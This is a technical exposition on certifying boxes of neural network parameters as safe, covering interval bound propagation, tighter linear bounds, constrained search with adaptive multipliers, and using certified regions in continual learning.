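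The size $|T(\alpha)|$ is the volume of the box. For 78,400 weights with intervals of width 0.01, it is $10^{-156{,}800}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Anisimov and colleagues therefore maximise the logarithm of the volume, which turns the product of the widths into a sum. Their boxes are centred on the trained parameters, so up to a constant the sum is $\sum_i \log \alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is now the half-width for parameter $i$. The same box is largest under both measures, but the gradient of $\log \alpha_i$ is $1/\alpha_i$, so a small increase in width raises the objective most for the narrowest intervals.

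Choosing $\lambda$ once and keeping it fixed, as a penalty, would be simpler, but we would have to know the solution to choose the right value. In the two-weight example, take a square box centred on $(1,1)$ with half-width $r$. Its bound is $B = 2r + r^2$ and the threshold is 0.5, so the largest certified half-width is $\sqrt{1.5} - 1 \approx 0.225$. If we use $r$ as the measure of size and fix $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is largest at $r = 1/(2\lambda) - 1$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ this gives 0.25, which violates the constraint, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it gives 0, which shrinks the box to a point. Only $\lambda \approx 0.408$ gives the largest certified half-width.

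Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found the same difficulty when training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty values across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 did.

### Why the last box can fail

An adaptive multiplier reacts only after the constraint has been violated, and it takes time to come down again. In the two-weight example, we can start from $r = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$ with step sizes $\eta_p = 0.1$ and $\eta_d = 1$. Some of the first 11 steps are:

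| Step | Half-width $r$ | $\lambda$ | Bound $B$ (limit 0.5) | True lowest output (at least 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.440 | 0.640 | certified |
| 4 | 0.351 | 0.190 | 0.824 | 0.422 | unsafe |
| 6 | 0.219 | 0.735 | 0.486 | 0.610 | certified |
| 8 | 0.123 | 0.528 | 0.260 | 0.770 | certified |
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.129 | 0.508 | 0.596 | safe but not certified |
| 11 | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.498 | unsafe |

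The box grows past the limit because $\lambda$ is still 0, and then shrinks too far because $\lambda$ has become too large. Near the solution, these swings get about 4% smaller with each step, so the half-width settles at 0.225. Stopping after step 11 would give an unsafe box.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe the same swings in and out of the permitted set as a common problem when training networks under constraints. They add that these updates can fail to reach some solutions when the problem isn't convex. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which proves that alternating updates converge quickly near a solution. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires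 the function to curve strongly in both variables, and the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$.

Random sampling adds noise because a batch can be easier than the full sample, so the constraint can appear to hold when it doesn't. For their image classifiers, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran 200 steps with batches of 400 examples.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) reduces the swings with a controller borrowed from engineering that also accounts for how the violation is changing. If the violation is already shrinking, the multiplier rises more slowly and overshoots less. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that a closely related update converges to every well-behaved local solution when it starts close enough. But convergence is a long-run property, so the box reached after 200 steps still needs its own proof.

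Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore compute a final certificate after the search. They define it as the exact maximum of the score over the box, but computing that maximum is the intractable inner problem again, so in practice the certificate has to be a sound bound, such as the one from IBP. The search can use noisy batches and badly chosen step sizes because the safety of the result depends only on the certificate.

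If a box fails the certificate, we can shrink it towards the trained parameters by the same factor in every dimension and check again. IBP bounds never get worse as the box shrinks this way, and they are exact at zero width, so bisection on the factor finds a smaller box that passes. Both groups instead save boxes during the search and certify them afterwards, and Anisimov and colleagues keep the last one that passes.

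### A smooth score for the search

The gradient steps need a score that changes smoothly, and the error rate does not. It stays constant while the weights move a little and then jumps when a prediction changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace accuracy with soft accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the right class:

$$\text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{softmax}\big(f^\theta(x_i)\big)_{y_i} .$$

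For the cat picture above, this probability is 0.88 in the trained network and 0.72 with the worst-case logits. As the box grows, the worst-case probability falls gradually, so the optimiser can determine which intervals account for most of the drop.

Soft accuracy can be far above or below true accuracy. With two classes, a model that gives the right class a probability of 0.55 on every example has a soft accuracy of 55% but a true accuracy of 100%. A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.99 on half of the examples and 0.49 on the rest has a soft accuracy of 74% but a true accuracy of 50%. A model can therefore meet a threshold for soft accuracy without meeting the same threshold for true accuracy.

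A weaker link between soft accuracy and error rate would be sound. If the model gets an example wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the right one, so the right class has at most ½. Each error therefore lowers that example's soft accuracy by at least ½, and the error rate is at most twice the shortfall from 100%. For example, a soft accuracy of 95% proves an error rate of at most 10%. But this bound would be loose, since even the cat picture, which every model in the box gets right, would count as more than half an error.

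The final certificate avoids this loss by using true accuracy. An example passes if the lowest possible logit of the right class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, and the share of examples that pass is a guaranteed accuracy for the whole box. *Cooper* also supports a compromise, in which the true specification controls the multiplier and the smooth score is used only for the gradient of the main variables.

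### SafeAdapt: when several actions are safe

In reinforcement learning, a state can have several safe actions, so there is no single right class. SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, starts from a list of all states in which at least one action could lead directly to harm, together with the safe actions in each. In one test environment, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and the list contains every square next to a hole. The specification requires the policy's most likely action to be safe in every listed state.

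The smooth score for a state is the total probability of its safe actions. To bound it from below over a box, we take the lowest logits for the safe actions and the highest for the unsafe ones. The policy's score is the lowest total in any listed state. Minimising over models and states gives the same value in either order, so bounding each state separately doesn't loosen the bound, whereas it can make a bound on an average error rate much looser.

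If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability is above $M/(1+M)$, the most likely action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(1+M)$ and all the unsafe ones together have less. SafeAdapt applies one threshold to every state, using the largest $M$ on the list. This is sound because the threshold rises with $M$, but it is stricter than necessary for states with fewer safe actions. With four actions, a listed state can have up to three safe ones, which gives a threshold of 0.75, while a state with one safe action would need only 0.5.

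A safe policy can fail this test. Anisimov and colleagues describe a state with one safe action, which has probability 0.25, and four unsafe actions with probability 0.1875 each. The policy takes the safe action, but 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5.

Below the threshold, a higher total doesn't always mean a safer policy. In another of the paper's examples, two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, for a total of 0.60, and an unsafe one has 0.40. The policy acts safely because the most likely action is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total rises to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most likely. An optimiser that only raised the total could therefore make a safe policy unsafe, so SafeAdapt imposes the threshold as a constraint.

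Many policies that fail the test can pass if all their logits are divided by a positive number $\tau$, called the temperature. This leaves the order of the logits unchanged, and a value below 1 moves probability towards the top action. In the example with four unsafe actions, $\tau = 0.2$ raises the safe action's probability from 0.25 to 0.51, just above the threshold. Anisimov and colleagues choose the temperature so that the trained policy passes before the search begins, since otherwise the search would have no certified box to start from.

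## How much is lost by relaxing, and can tighter bounds recover it?

The relaxed problem returns safe regions, but they can be much smaller than the largest safe one. In the two-weight example, the best box covers 68% of the safe set because of its shape. The box that IBP certifies has 60% of the best box's area, so it covers 41% of the safe set. Three other losses don't occur in this example because it has only one input, its score is already smooth, and we could find the best box by hand.

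| Source of loss | Why the region shrinks | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | A box can't follow the boundary of the safe set | Several boxes, or a zonotope |
| Bound on the network | IBP treats quantities that share a weight as independent | Tighter bounds |
| One bound per example | Each example gets its own worst model | Checking examples together |
| Smooth score | The search limits probabilities instead of errors | Rescaling the logits |
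| Local search | Gradient steps can settle on a box that only beats its neighbours | Several starting points |

The last loss is the easiest to reduce. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only local optima, but each box is certified separately, so a developer can repeat the search and keep the largest certified box.

### Two logits that share a hidden unit

Suppose a network has one adjustable weight $w$, whose trained value is 1, and one hidden unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w)$. The logit is $2h$ for the right class and $h$ for the wrong class. The right class has the higher logit whenever $w$ is positive, so every half-width $r$ below 1 is safe.

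IBP bounds $h$ between $1-r$ and $1+r$. The lowest logit of the right class is then $2(1-r)$ and the highest logit of the wrong class is $1+r$, so the first exceeds the second only if $r < 1/3$. With $r = 0.5$, for example, IBP compares the right class's logit at $w = 0.5$ with the wrong class's logit at $w = 1.5$, although no single model produces both.

We can avoid this error by subtracting the logits before computing the bound. The difference is $2h - h = h$, which is at least $1-r$, so every half-width below 1 passes. Kaulen and colleagues define IBP for classifiers using these logit differences. The change adds almost no computation, but with the centre-and-radius formula it tightens the bound only where a hidden unit's weights for the two classes have the same sign. In the previous section's cat and dog example, no unit has such weights, so the margin bound stays at 0.92. If we also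 multiply the interval endpoints directly, the bound rises to 1.00, the true value.

If each of the $p$ widths shrank threefold, the volume would fall by a factor of $3^p$, which is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ for only 100 weights. The $p$-th root of the volume ratio is therefore more informative for comparing regions, because it gives the average loss in width per weight.

In the same network, using the smooth score can shrink the certified region. If the search required a soft accuracy of 60%, the margin would have to be at least $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$, and IBP with separate logits would allow a half-width of 0.198 instead of 0.333. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.2 raises the half-width to 0.306. A very low temperature would recover nearly all of the lost width, but it would also make the probabilities almost flat away from the decision boundary, leaving the optimiser little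 gradient to follow.

### Two examples that cannot both fail

Suppose a dataset consists of two identical inputs with opposite labels, perhaps because of a labelling mistake. Every model predicts the same label for both inputs, so it gets exactly one right. The true accuracy is therefore 50% everywhere in parameter space.

If a box contains some models that predict the first class and others that predict the second, then for each example, some model in the box gets it wrong. Bounding the examples separately can therefore certify only 0% accuracy. A tighter bound on the network can't help, because even the exact worst case for each example gives the same result.

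The loss can be even larger with more examples. If each of $N$ examples fails only in its own small part of the box, the worst model has an error rate of $1/N$. But every example fails somewhere in the box, so the bound is 100%. The loss is unlikely to be this large for trained models, since difficult examples often fail together, but it depends on the data and the box and has to be measured.

Linear bounds, discussed below, could reduce this loss for smooth scores. If the score of example $i$ is at most $a_i \cdot \theta' + b_i$ throughout the box, we can average these bounds before finding the worst $\theta'$. Coefficients with opposite signs then cancel in the average. IBP doesn't allow this cancellation because it reduces each example's bound to a single number before averaging.

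### Why early layers end up nearly frozen

For a single layer with known inputs, the interval for each unit is exact. The error starts in the next layer, where IBP combines the units as if all of them could reach their worst values at once. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how the errors build up because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. The error grows exponentially with depth, according to *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024).

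The growth is easy to calculate for a pair of layers that undo each other. The first layer computes $a = x + y$ and $b = x - y$, and the second recovers $x = (a+b)/2$ and $y = (a-b)/2$. We can add biases that keep the values positive, so that ReLUs between the layers change nothing. If $x$ and $y$ can each vary by 0.1, so can the outputs. The IBP bounds allow $a$ and $b$ to vary by 0.2, and therefore allow the outputs to vary by 0.2 as well.

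The two layers have doubled the interval's width without changing the values. If the layers instead take suitable sums and differences of 64 values, each pair of layers multiplies the width by 64, and two pairs multiply it by 4,096. In trained networks, one layer rarely reverses another exactly, but weights of mixed sign produce some of the same cancellation, which IBP does not account for.

This affects the early layers most because their uncertainty passes through all the later ones. Suppose we maximise the sum of the log half-widths, $\sum_i \log \alpha_i$, subject to $B(\alpha) \le \delta$. At the best box,

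$$\frac{1}{\alpha_i} = \lambda \frac{\partial B}{\partial \alpha_i},$$

so the width of each interval is inversely proportional to how strongly it affects the bound. If IBP exaggerates the effect of an early weight 4,096 times, that weight gets an interval about 4,096 times narrower than a late weight with the same true effect.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect this pattern in their own regions and warn that in deep networks the early layers can become effectively frozen. Some of the narrowing may be justified, since a change in an early layer can affect every later layer. They also attribute the numerical problems of InterContiNet, the earlier interval method, to the looseness of IBP. InterContiNet's published learning rates range from $10^{3}$ to $10^{-20}$.

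### Linear bounds, zonotopes and branching

A tighter method has to track how quantities depend on each other. The closely related methods CROWN and DeepPoly bound each unit above and below by linear expressions in earlier quantities. A zonotope method such as DeepZ writes each unit as a linear expression in shared noise variables. In the example with logits $2h$ and $h$, both kinds of method use the fact that $h = w$ as long as $w$ stays positive, so they find the exact difference.

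They still have to approximate a ReLU whose input $v$ can be positive or negative. For $v$ between $-1$ and 1, the usual approximations are:

| Method | Lower limit on $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ | Upper limit | Area between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $0$ | $1$ | 2 |
| DeepZ | $v/2$ | $(v+1)/2$ | 1 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | $0$ | $(v+1)/2$ | 1 |
| Convex hull | $\max(0, v)$ | $(v+1)/2$ | 0.5 |

The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph.

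Uncertain weights add a second approximation, because each layer now multiplies two unknowns. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, chose intervals partly because they are easy to multiply, unlike more general shapes. A linear bound on a product does exist. If $w_1 \ge a_1$ and $w_2 \ge a_2$, then $(w_1 - a_1)(w_2 - a_2) \ge 0$, and therefore

$$w_1 w_2 \;\ge\; a_1 w_2 + a_2 w_1 - a_1 a_2 .$$

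For non-negative $a_1$ and $a_2$, the lowest value of the right-hand side is $a_1 a_2$, the true minimum. In the two-weight example, this bound would certify the largest safe box.

The main drawback of tighter linear bounds is memory. A linear bound over a region of inputs needs one coefficient per input value, but a bound over a region of parameters needs one per parameter. For a network with 784-pixel images as input and two layers of 100 units, IBP stores 200 numbers for the second layer. Linear bounds on the same units, written in terms of the 78,400 first-layer weights, need 7.84 million coefficients for the lower limits and as many for the upper ones, and the coefficients differ for each example. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that needs less memory because it uses IBP for the hidden layers and linear expressions only for the outputs.

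Software for tight bounds is improving quickly. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million units. In their tests, no competing DeepPoly implementation completed a network with more than about 968,000 units. But these tests covered regions of inputs and kept the weights fixed, so they avoided both the products and the extra coefficients.

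Branching instead cuts the region into pieces, bounds each piece, and accepts the region if all the pieces pass. In the example with logits $2h$ and $h$, IBP certifies an interval $[a, b]$ when $b < 2a$. It cannot certify $[0.5, 1.5]$ as a whole, but it certifies both $[0.5, 0.9]$ and $[0.9, 1.5]$. For intervals centered at 1, a half-width of 0.9 takes five pieces, and 0.99 takes eight.

Cutting the interval in two works well for one weight, but doing so for each of $p$ weights gives $2^p$ pieces. Verifiers for networks with fixed weights usually branch on ReLUs instead, treating the active and inactive cases separately. Mao and colleagues note that the computation required by the best verifiers still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

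### MIBP-Cert: exact programs for training

The most detailed evidence on how much exact bounds help in parameter space, and how much computation they take, comes from a related problem. An attacker may alter every value in the training data by up to $\epsilon$, and we want a box that contains all the parameters that training could then produce. Unlike a certified region, this box isn't chosen to be safe, and a loose bound makes it too large rather than too small. But after training, we again have to check a model's behaviour throughout a box of parameters.

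FullCert uses intervals to track the possible parameter values through training. Each step subtracts a gradient interval from a parameter interval, which adds their radii, so the box of possible parameters can never shrink. Even in a simplified convex setting, training can diverge once the box contains the optimum. The paper identifies this over-approximation as the method's main limitation.

MIBP-Cert writes a whole training step as a mixed-integer bilinear program, covering the network's output, the gradient and the update. A solver then runs two optimisations per parameter to find its smallest and largest new values. These values define the box from which the next step starts. The bounds from each step are exact for its starting box, but the dependence between parameters is lost between steps, because solving a single program for the whole of training would take too much computation.

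Lorenz and colleagues compared the methods on Two Moons, a toy dataset with two classes of points in interleaving half circles. They also included an earlier version of the approach that Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend to several kinds of bound. That version used linear bounds together with IBP for the network's outputs and plain intervals for the gradients. The accuracies below hold for every permitted change to the training data:

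| | FullCert | Linear bounds and intervals | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| $\epsilon = 0.001$ | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Time per epoch, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 19 s |

Exact steps made no difference for small changes, but they gained about 10 percentage points for the largest. FullCert's figure for that case is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs, and it comes from the earlier paper rather than a new run. MIBP-Cert also guaranteed higher accuracy than FullCert on a breast cancer dataset, with 94% against 83% at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 51% against 38% at $\epsilon = 0.01$.

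Training time rises steeply with network size. One epoch took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. The solver also explored far more branches when the batch size and $\epsilon$ were both larger. In the first two training steps, the number of branches rose from 4 with batches of 10 examples and $\epsilon = 0.01$ to 174,552 with batches of 100 and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

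Certifying a box already chosen takes less work because it involves no training. MIBP-Cert's prediction step does this for one example by minimising the difference between each pair of logits over the box. A developer could run this step only on the examples that IBP leaves undecided. If a specification requires 90% accuracy and IBP already guarantees 88%, the solver needs to certify only another 2% of the examples as correct. Even so, a layer with 78,400 weights is far larger than those in these experiments.

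### Do tighter bounds make the search worse?

In certified training, which looks for weights that make a network robust to changes in its input, tighter bounds have often produced worse networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares several relaxations by using each to train the same small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training with IBP gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while CROWN gave 70.2% and DeepZ 69.8%, although both are much tighter than IBP on an ordinarily trained network. The paper proves that a perfect optimiser would never do worse with a strictly tighter bound, so the worse results must come from the optimisation.

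The first cause they identify is that some tight bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, CROWN's lower bound is 1 at $w = 0$ but close to 0 for $w$ just above 0, because the method switches to a different line below the ReLU. Such a jump does not show up in the gradient. The second cause is that tight bounds can depend on the weights in a very complicated way, which creates many local optima. DeepZ, for example, has no jumps but does have this second problem.

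Smoothing removes part of the difficulty. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss, or its gradient, over small random changes to the weights. For a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DeepPoly with smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 54.9%, compared with 45.4% for plain IBP and 53.8% for the best IBP-based method. But ordinary IBP training still beat smoothed DeepPoly on a smaller network and with larger changes to the inputs, and DeepPoly required too much computation for the seven-layer network used in recent work.

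According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is still at the core of all recent leading methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the usual practice of training with IBP and using tighter bounds in the verifier that checks the finished network.

The paradox should carry over only partly to the choice of a region. Certified training can adapt the weights so that IBP bounds the network well. Here the weights are fixed, usually after ordinary training, and tighter bounds certify more on such networks. The jumps should also be rarer. CROWN switches lines when the centre of a ReLU's input interval crosses zero. Widening a box that stays centred on the trained weights doesn't move these centres in the first hidden layer, though it can in deeper layers.

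Even if a tight bound steers the search badly, it need not make the final region smaller. We can search with IBP, then use the tighter bound to test whether the box can grow, and keep the IBP box if it can't. CROWN is sometimes looser than IBP, so it is best to take the better of the two bounds for each example. If a ReLU's input lies in $[-1.1, 1]$, CROWN's lower limit on the output is 0, but for the smaller interval $[-0.9, 1]$ it is $-0.9$. IBP gives 0 in both cases. A box can therefore pass a CROWN check while a smaller box inside it fails, even though the smaller box is also safe.

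The search doesn't need a sound bound as long as the final check uses one. MTL-IBP, one of the methods benchmarked by Mao and colleagues, trains on a weighted average of an attack's loss and the IBP loss. On CIFAR-10 with small input changes, it reached a certified accuracy of 64.4%, against 56.0% for plain IBP. The same mixture could guide the choice of widths, but none of these experiments optimised widths around fixed weights, so we can only infer how much would carry over.

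### Measuring the gap

We can bracket the true loss without solving the exact problem. Fix the proportions of a box and multiply all its half-widths by a common factor $s$. Let $s_{\text{IBP}}$ be the largest factor that IBP certifies, and $s_{\text{attack}}$ the smallest at which an attack finds a model that violates the specification. The largest safe factor $s^*$ satisfies

$$s_{\text{IBP}} \;\le\; s^* \;\le\; s_{\text{attack}} .$$

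In the two-weight example, IBP certifies square boxes centred on the trained weights up to a half-width of 0.225. Gradient steps that lower the output lead to the box's lower left corner, where violations first appear at half-widths just above 0.293. The largest safe box is therefore at most 1.3 times as wide in each weight as the certified one, and in this example 0.293 is the true limit.

Fixing the box's proportions matters because an attack-based search that also varied them would have to find the largest box that passes the attack to give a valid upper limit. A local search might stop at a box smaller than the largest safe one.

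Results for input regions suggest that the bracket may be wide for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 with small input changes, the MTL-IBP network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark had a certified accuracy of 64.4% and an accuracy under attack of 67.7%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a 3.3-point range. A network trained only against attacks had an accuracy under attack of 72.4% but a certified accuracy of about zero. The verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten examples. This network may be more robust than the first, but its bracket is too wide to tell.

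For a fixed box, comparing two kinds of attack helps show where the loss comes from. A joint attack searches for one model that gets as many examples wrong as possible, while separate attacks search for a different bad model for each example. If both are strong, the difference between their error rates estimates the loss from bounding examples one at a time. The gap between the separate attacks' error rate and the IBP bound is at least as large as the loss from the network bound.

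With logits $2h$ and $h$ and a half-width of 0.5, the joint and separate attacks both find no errors, while the IBP bound allows 100% error, so the right fix is a tighter bound on the network. With the two contradictory labels, the joint attack finds 50% error, while the separate attacks find 100%, which matches the IBP bound, so only checking the examples together can lower the bound.

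## Is the largest certified region the most useful one?

Tighter bounds can enlarge a certified region, but a larger region isn't always more useful. The argument for preferring a larger region applies only when one region contains the other. It therefore doesn't apply to two different maximal boxes, because neither can contain the other, even if they overlap.

In the two-weight example, the largest safe box is $[0.707, 2]^2$, with an area of 1.67. The box $[0.5, 2] \times [1, 2]$ is also safe and maximal, with an area of 1.5. Suppose the loss on a new task is the squared distance from the point $(0.5, 1.5)$. The smaller box contains this point, so its best loss is 0. The closest point in the larger box is $(0.707, 1.5)$, where the loss is 0.043.

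For certified regions of inputs, *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) calls one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's, and uses volume as a separate measure of size. To show that an ellipsoid is superior to a ball with the same center, the paper checks that the ellipsoid's shortest axis is at least as long as the ball's diameter. Lengthening any other axis adds volume but does not help the ellipsoid pass this check.

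A new task needs some weights to move much more than others, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a certified region may be large only in directions that don't help. Volume would be a good guide if the best parameters for the new task were equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide area around the trained model, because the chance that a region contains them would then be proportional to its volume.

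### Where the volume goes

To see which directions these are, let $d_i$ be the width of the interval for parameter $i$. For small widths, the bound on the worst score rises roughly in proportion to each width, at a rate $s_i$ that we can call the parameter's sensitivity. The slack $m$ is the difference between the threshold and the trained model's score. The problem of maximising log-volume is then

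$$\max_{d}\; \sum_{i=1}^{p} \log d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{p} s_i d_i \le m .$$

As with the nearly frozen early layers, each width at the optimum is inversely proportional to the parameter's sensitivity. The $p$ products $s_i d_i$ are therefore equal and add up to $m$, which gives

$$d_i = \frac{m}{p\, s_i} .$$

Each parameter therefore uses an equal share of the slack, $m/p$, whether or not the next task needs it. This equal split is the global optimum of the linearised problem because, as Behroozi shows, finding the largest box in a shape with flat faces is a convex problem.

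With two parameters, a slack of 1 and sensitivities of 1 and 0.01, maximising log-volume gives widths of 0.5 and 50. Maximising the sum of the widths gives 0 and 100, because one unit of slack allows a width of 1 for the first parameter or 100 for the second. Log-volume leaves the first parameter some room, but both measures give a much wider interval to the second, which hardly matters to the old task.

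If the bound doesn't depend on a parameter, the formula gives that parameter an infinite width. The same problem arises for regions of inputs in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023). The classifier in that paper keeps only the directions in which the training pictures vary most, 450 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and ignores the rest. Its certified regions extend without limit in the ignored directions, so Pfrommer et al. measure only the part inside the cube of possible pictures. The median volume is still $10^{706}$ times that of the best earlier method, but in the directions the classifier uses, the certified radius is about the same as for the standard method.

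*On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) maximises the same sum of logarithms over the pixels of an image. For a network adversarially trained to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, the intervals are narrow for pixels near the horizontal stroke, which only the 7 has, and wide for pixels in the vertical stroke, which both digits have.

Room in ignored directions is valuable for resisting attacks because an attacker may use any direction. Its value for learning depends on the next task. If a feature is zero in every old example but not in the new ones, the old task puts no limit on the weights that act on that feature. Those weights can change freely to fit the new task, and log-volume gives them all the room they could need. But if the new task relies on the same weights as the old one, as a new pair of handwritten digits probably does, log-volume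 puts most of the room where the new task doesn't need it.

### Why useful regions can appear early

In the example run whose region was still growing after 1,000 steps, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the regions allowing the best performance on the second task had appeared early. They suggest that the search keeps adding room for weights that contribute little to the output, while the weights that determine performance on the next task stay almost fixed.

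The linearised problem shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 weights and a slack of 1, and that one weight has a sensitivity of 1 while the other 99 have a sensitivity of 0.01. If all the widths start out equal and tiny, the gradient of log-volume is the same for each, so they grow together until they use up the slack at a width of about 0.50. After that, the search can only gain volume by shrinking the sensitive weight's width to widen the others. At the optimum, the sensitive weight has a width of 0.01 and the others have a width of 1. The volume has grown by a factor of nearly $10^{28}$ since the slack ran out, but the sensitive weight has lost 98% of its width. If the next task needs that weight to move, the best region is the one the search had reached when the slack ran out.

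Stopping early has much the same effect as limiting every width to a distance that training could plausibly cover. In the two-parameter example, a limit of 1 would change the widths from 0.5 and 50 to 0.99 and 1. The second weight would then use only 1% of the slack, leaving the rest for the first. Choosing the limit requires a rough idea of how far updates move the weights, but no data from the next task.

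### Keeping several regions

Since nobody knows in advance which step gives the best region, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stop the search before it converges and keep several of the regions saved along the way. In their main Split-MNIST experiments, which divide the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, they saved a region every 20 steps. When training on the next task proposes new parameters, they project onto one of the saved regions. They describe two ways to choose it:

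- By distance: project onto every region and take the one that changes the proposed parameters least.
- By loss: project onto every region and take the one whose projected model has the lowest loss on a batch of new data.

Distance is easier to compute but treats all weights alike. Suppose training moves one vital weight by 0.5 and ten irrelevant weights by 0.2 each. Region A allows only the vital weight to move, and region B allows only the irrelevant ones to move. Projecting onto A undoes the ten irrelevant changes, for a squared distance of $10 \times 0.04 = 0.4$. Projecting onto B undoes the vital change, for a squared distance of 0.25. Choosing by distance therefore selects B and loses what the model learned in training, while choosing by loss selects A. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues chose by loss in their language model experiments and on Split-CIFAR, a similar series of tasks with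 small photographs.

Certifying several regions on the same sample weakens the statistical guarantee a little. If we certify ten regions and choose between them later, the sample must not be misleading for any of them. To keep the total risk of a misleading sample at 5%, we can allow each region a risk of 0.5%. With 1,000 examples, this raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.039 to 0.051.

A developer could save regions from several searches, chosen to leave room for the parameters to change in different directions for different kinds of later task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose this but leave its practical effect to future work. Anisimov and colleagues, who use only the last certified region, note that it may contain no policy that reaches the goal of the new task.

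### Freezing weights

Another way to steer the search is to fix some weights at their trained values and maximise the region over the rest. Several measures of a weight's importance from continual learning can be used to choose which weights to fix. Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in the weight. Synaptic intelligence adds up how much the weight's movements during training reduced the loss.

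Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use these measures to choose which weights to freeze. If they have data only from the old task, they freeze the weights that matter most to that task. If they also have a lookahead buffer, a small sample of data from the next task, they can instead leave the weights that matter most to the next task free and freeze the rest.

They compared the two on Split-MNIST, in the version where the model must choose among all the digits seen so far without knowing which task a picture belongs to. The table gives accuracy on the second task, as the mean and standard deviation over 15 random seeds:

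| Data used to choose the frozen weights | Share frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Old task | 5% | 0.39 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.25 |
| Old task | 50% | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |
| Lookahead buffer | 50% | 0.37 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.18 |
| Lookahead buffer | 82.5% | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| Lookahead buffer | 95% | 0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.12 |

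An accuracy of 0.20 is worse than guessing between the two new digits. After the first task, the network confidently classifies every picture as one of the first two digits, so its weights have to move a long way before it predicts a new one. To shorten that distance, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also feed the network random noise during ordinary training and penalise confident predictions on it.

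Individual runs vary widely, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best average with lookahead (0.73, with a standard error of about 0.05) and the best without it (0.39, with a standard error of about 0.06). The size of the gain from old-task data is harder to estimate, because 0.39 is the best of fourteen averages. The gain is probably real, since every setting that froze between 5% and 30% of the weights averaged at least 0.28.

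The width formula explains part of this pattern. When we freeze $k$ of the $p$ weights, the others share the slack, and their widths become $m/((p-k)s_i)$. Freezing 82.5% makes each remaining interval 5.7 times as wide. Freezing 95% makes it 20 times as wide, but the few free weights apparently can't learn the new digits. But freezing 5% should widen the other intervals by only about 5%, which seems too little to double the accuracy. The linear approximation may be inaccurate here. Errors in interval bounds multiply from layer to layer, so fixing a few sensitive weights could tighten the bound considerably. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that freezing simplifies the optimisation.

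The search schedule may also have affected the comparison. The freezing experiments ran for 300 steps and saved a region only every 100 steps. If the search without freezing followed the same schedule, it would not have saved the early regions, and 0.20 would understate what it can achieve.

Freezing half of the weights, chosen by their importance for the old task, gave an accuracy of 0.14, lower than without freezing. This suggests that the old and new digits rely on many of the same weights. The choice of importance measure made almost no difference, which is reassuring because *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) finds that the usual way of computing Fisher information in continual learning is a very crude approximation.

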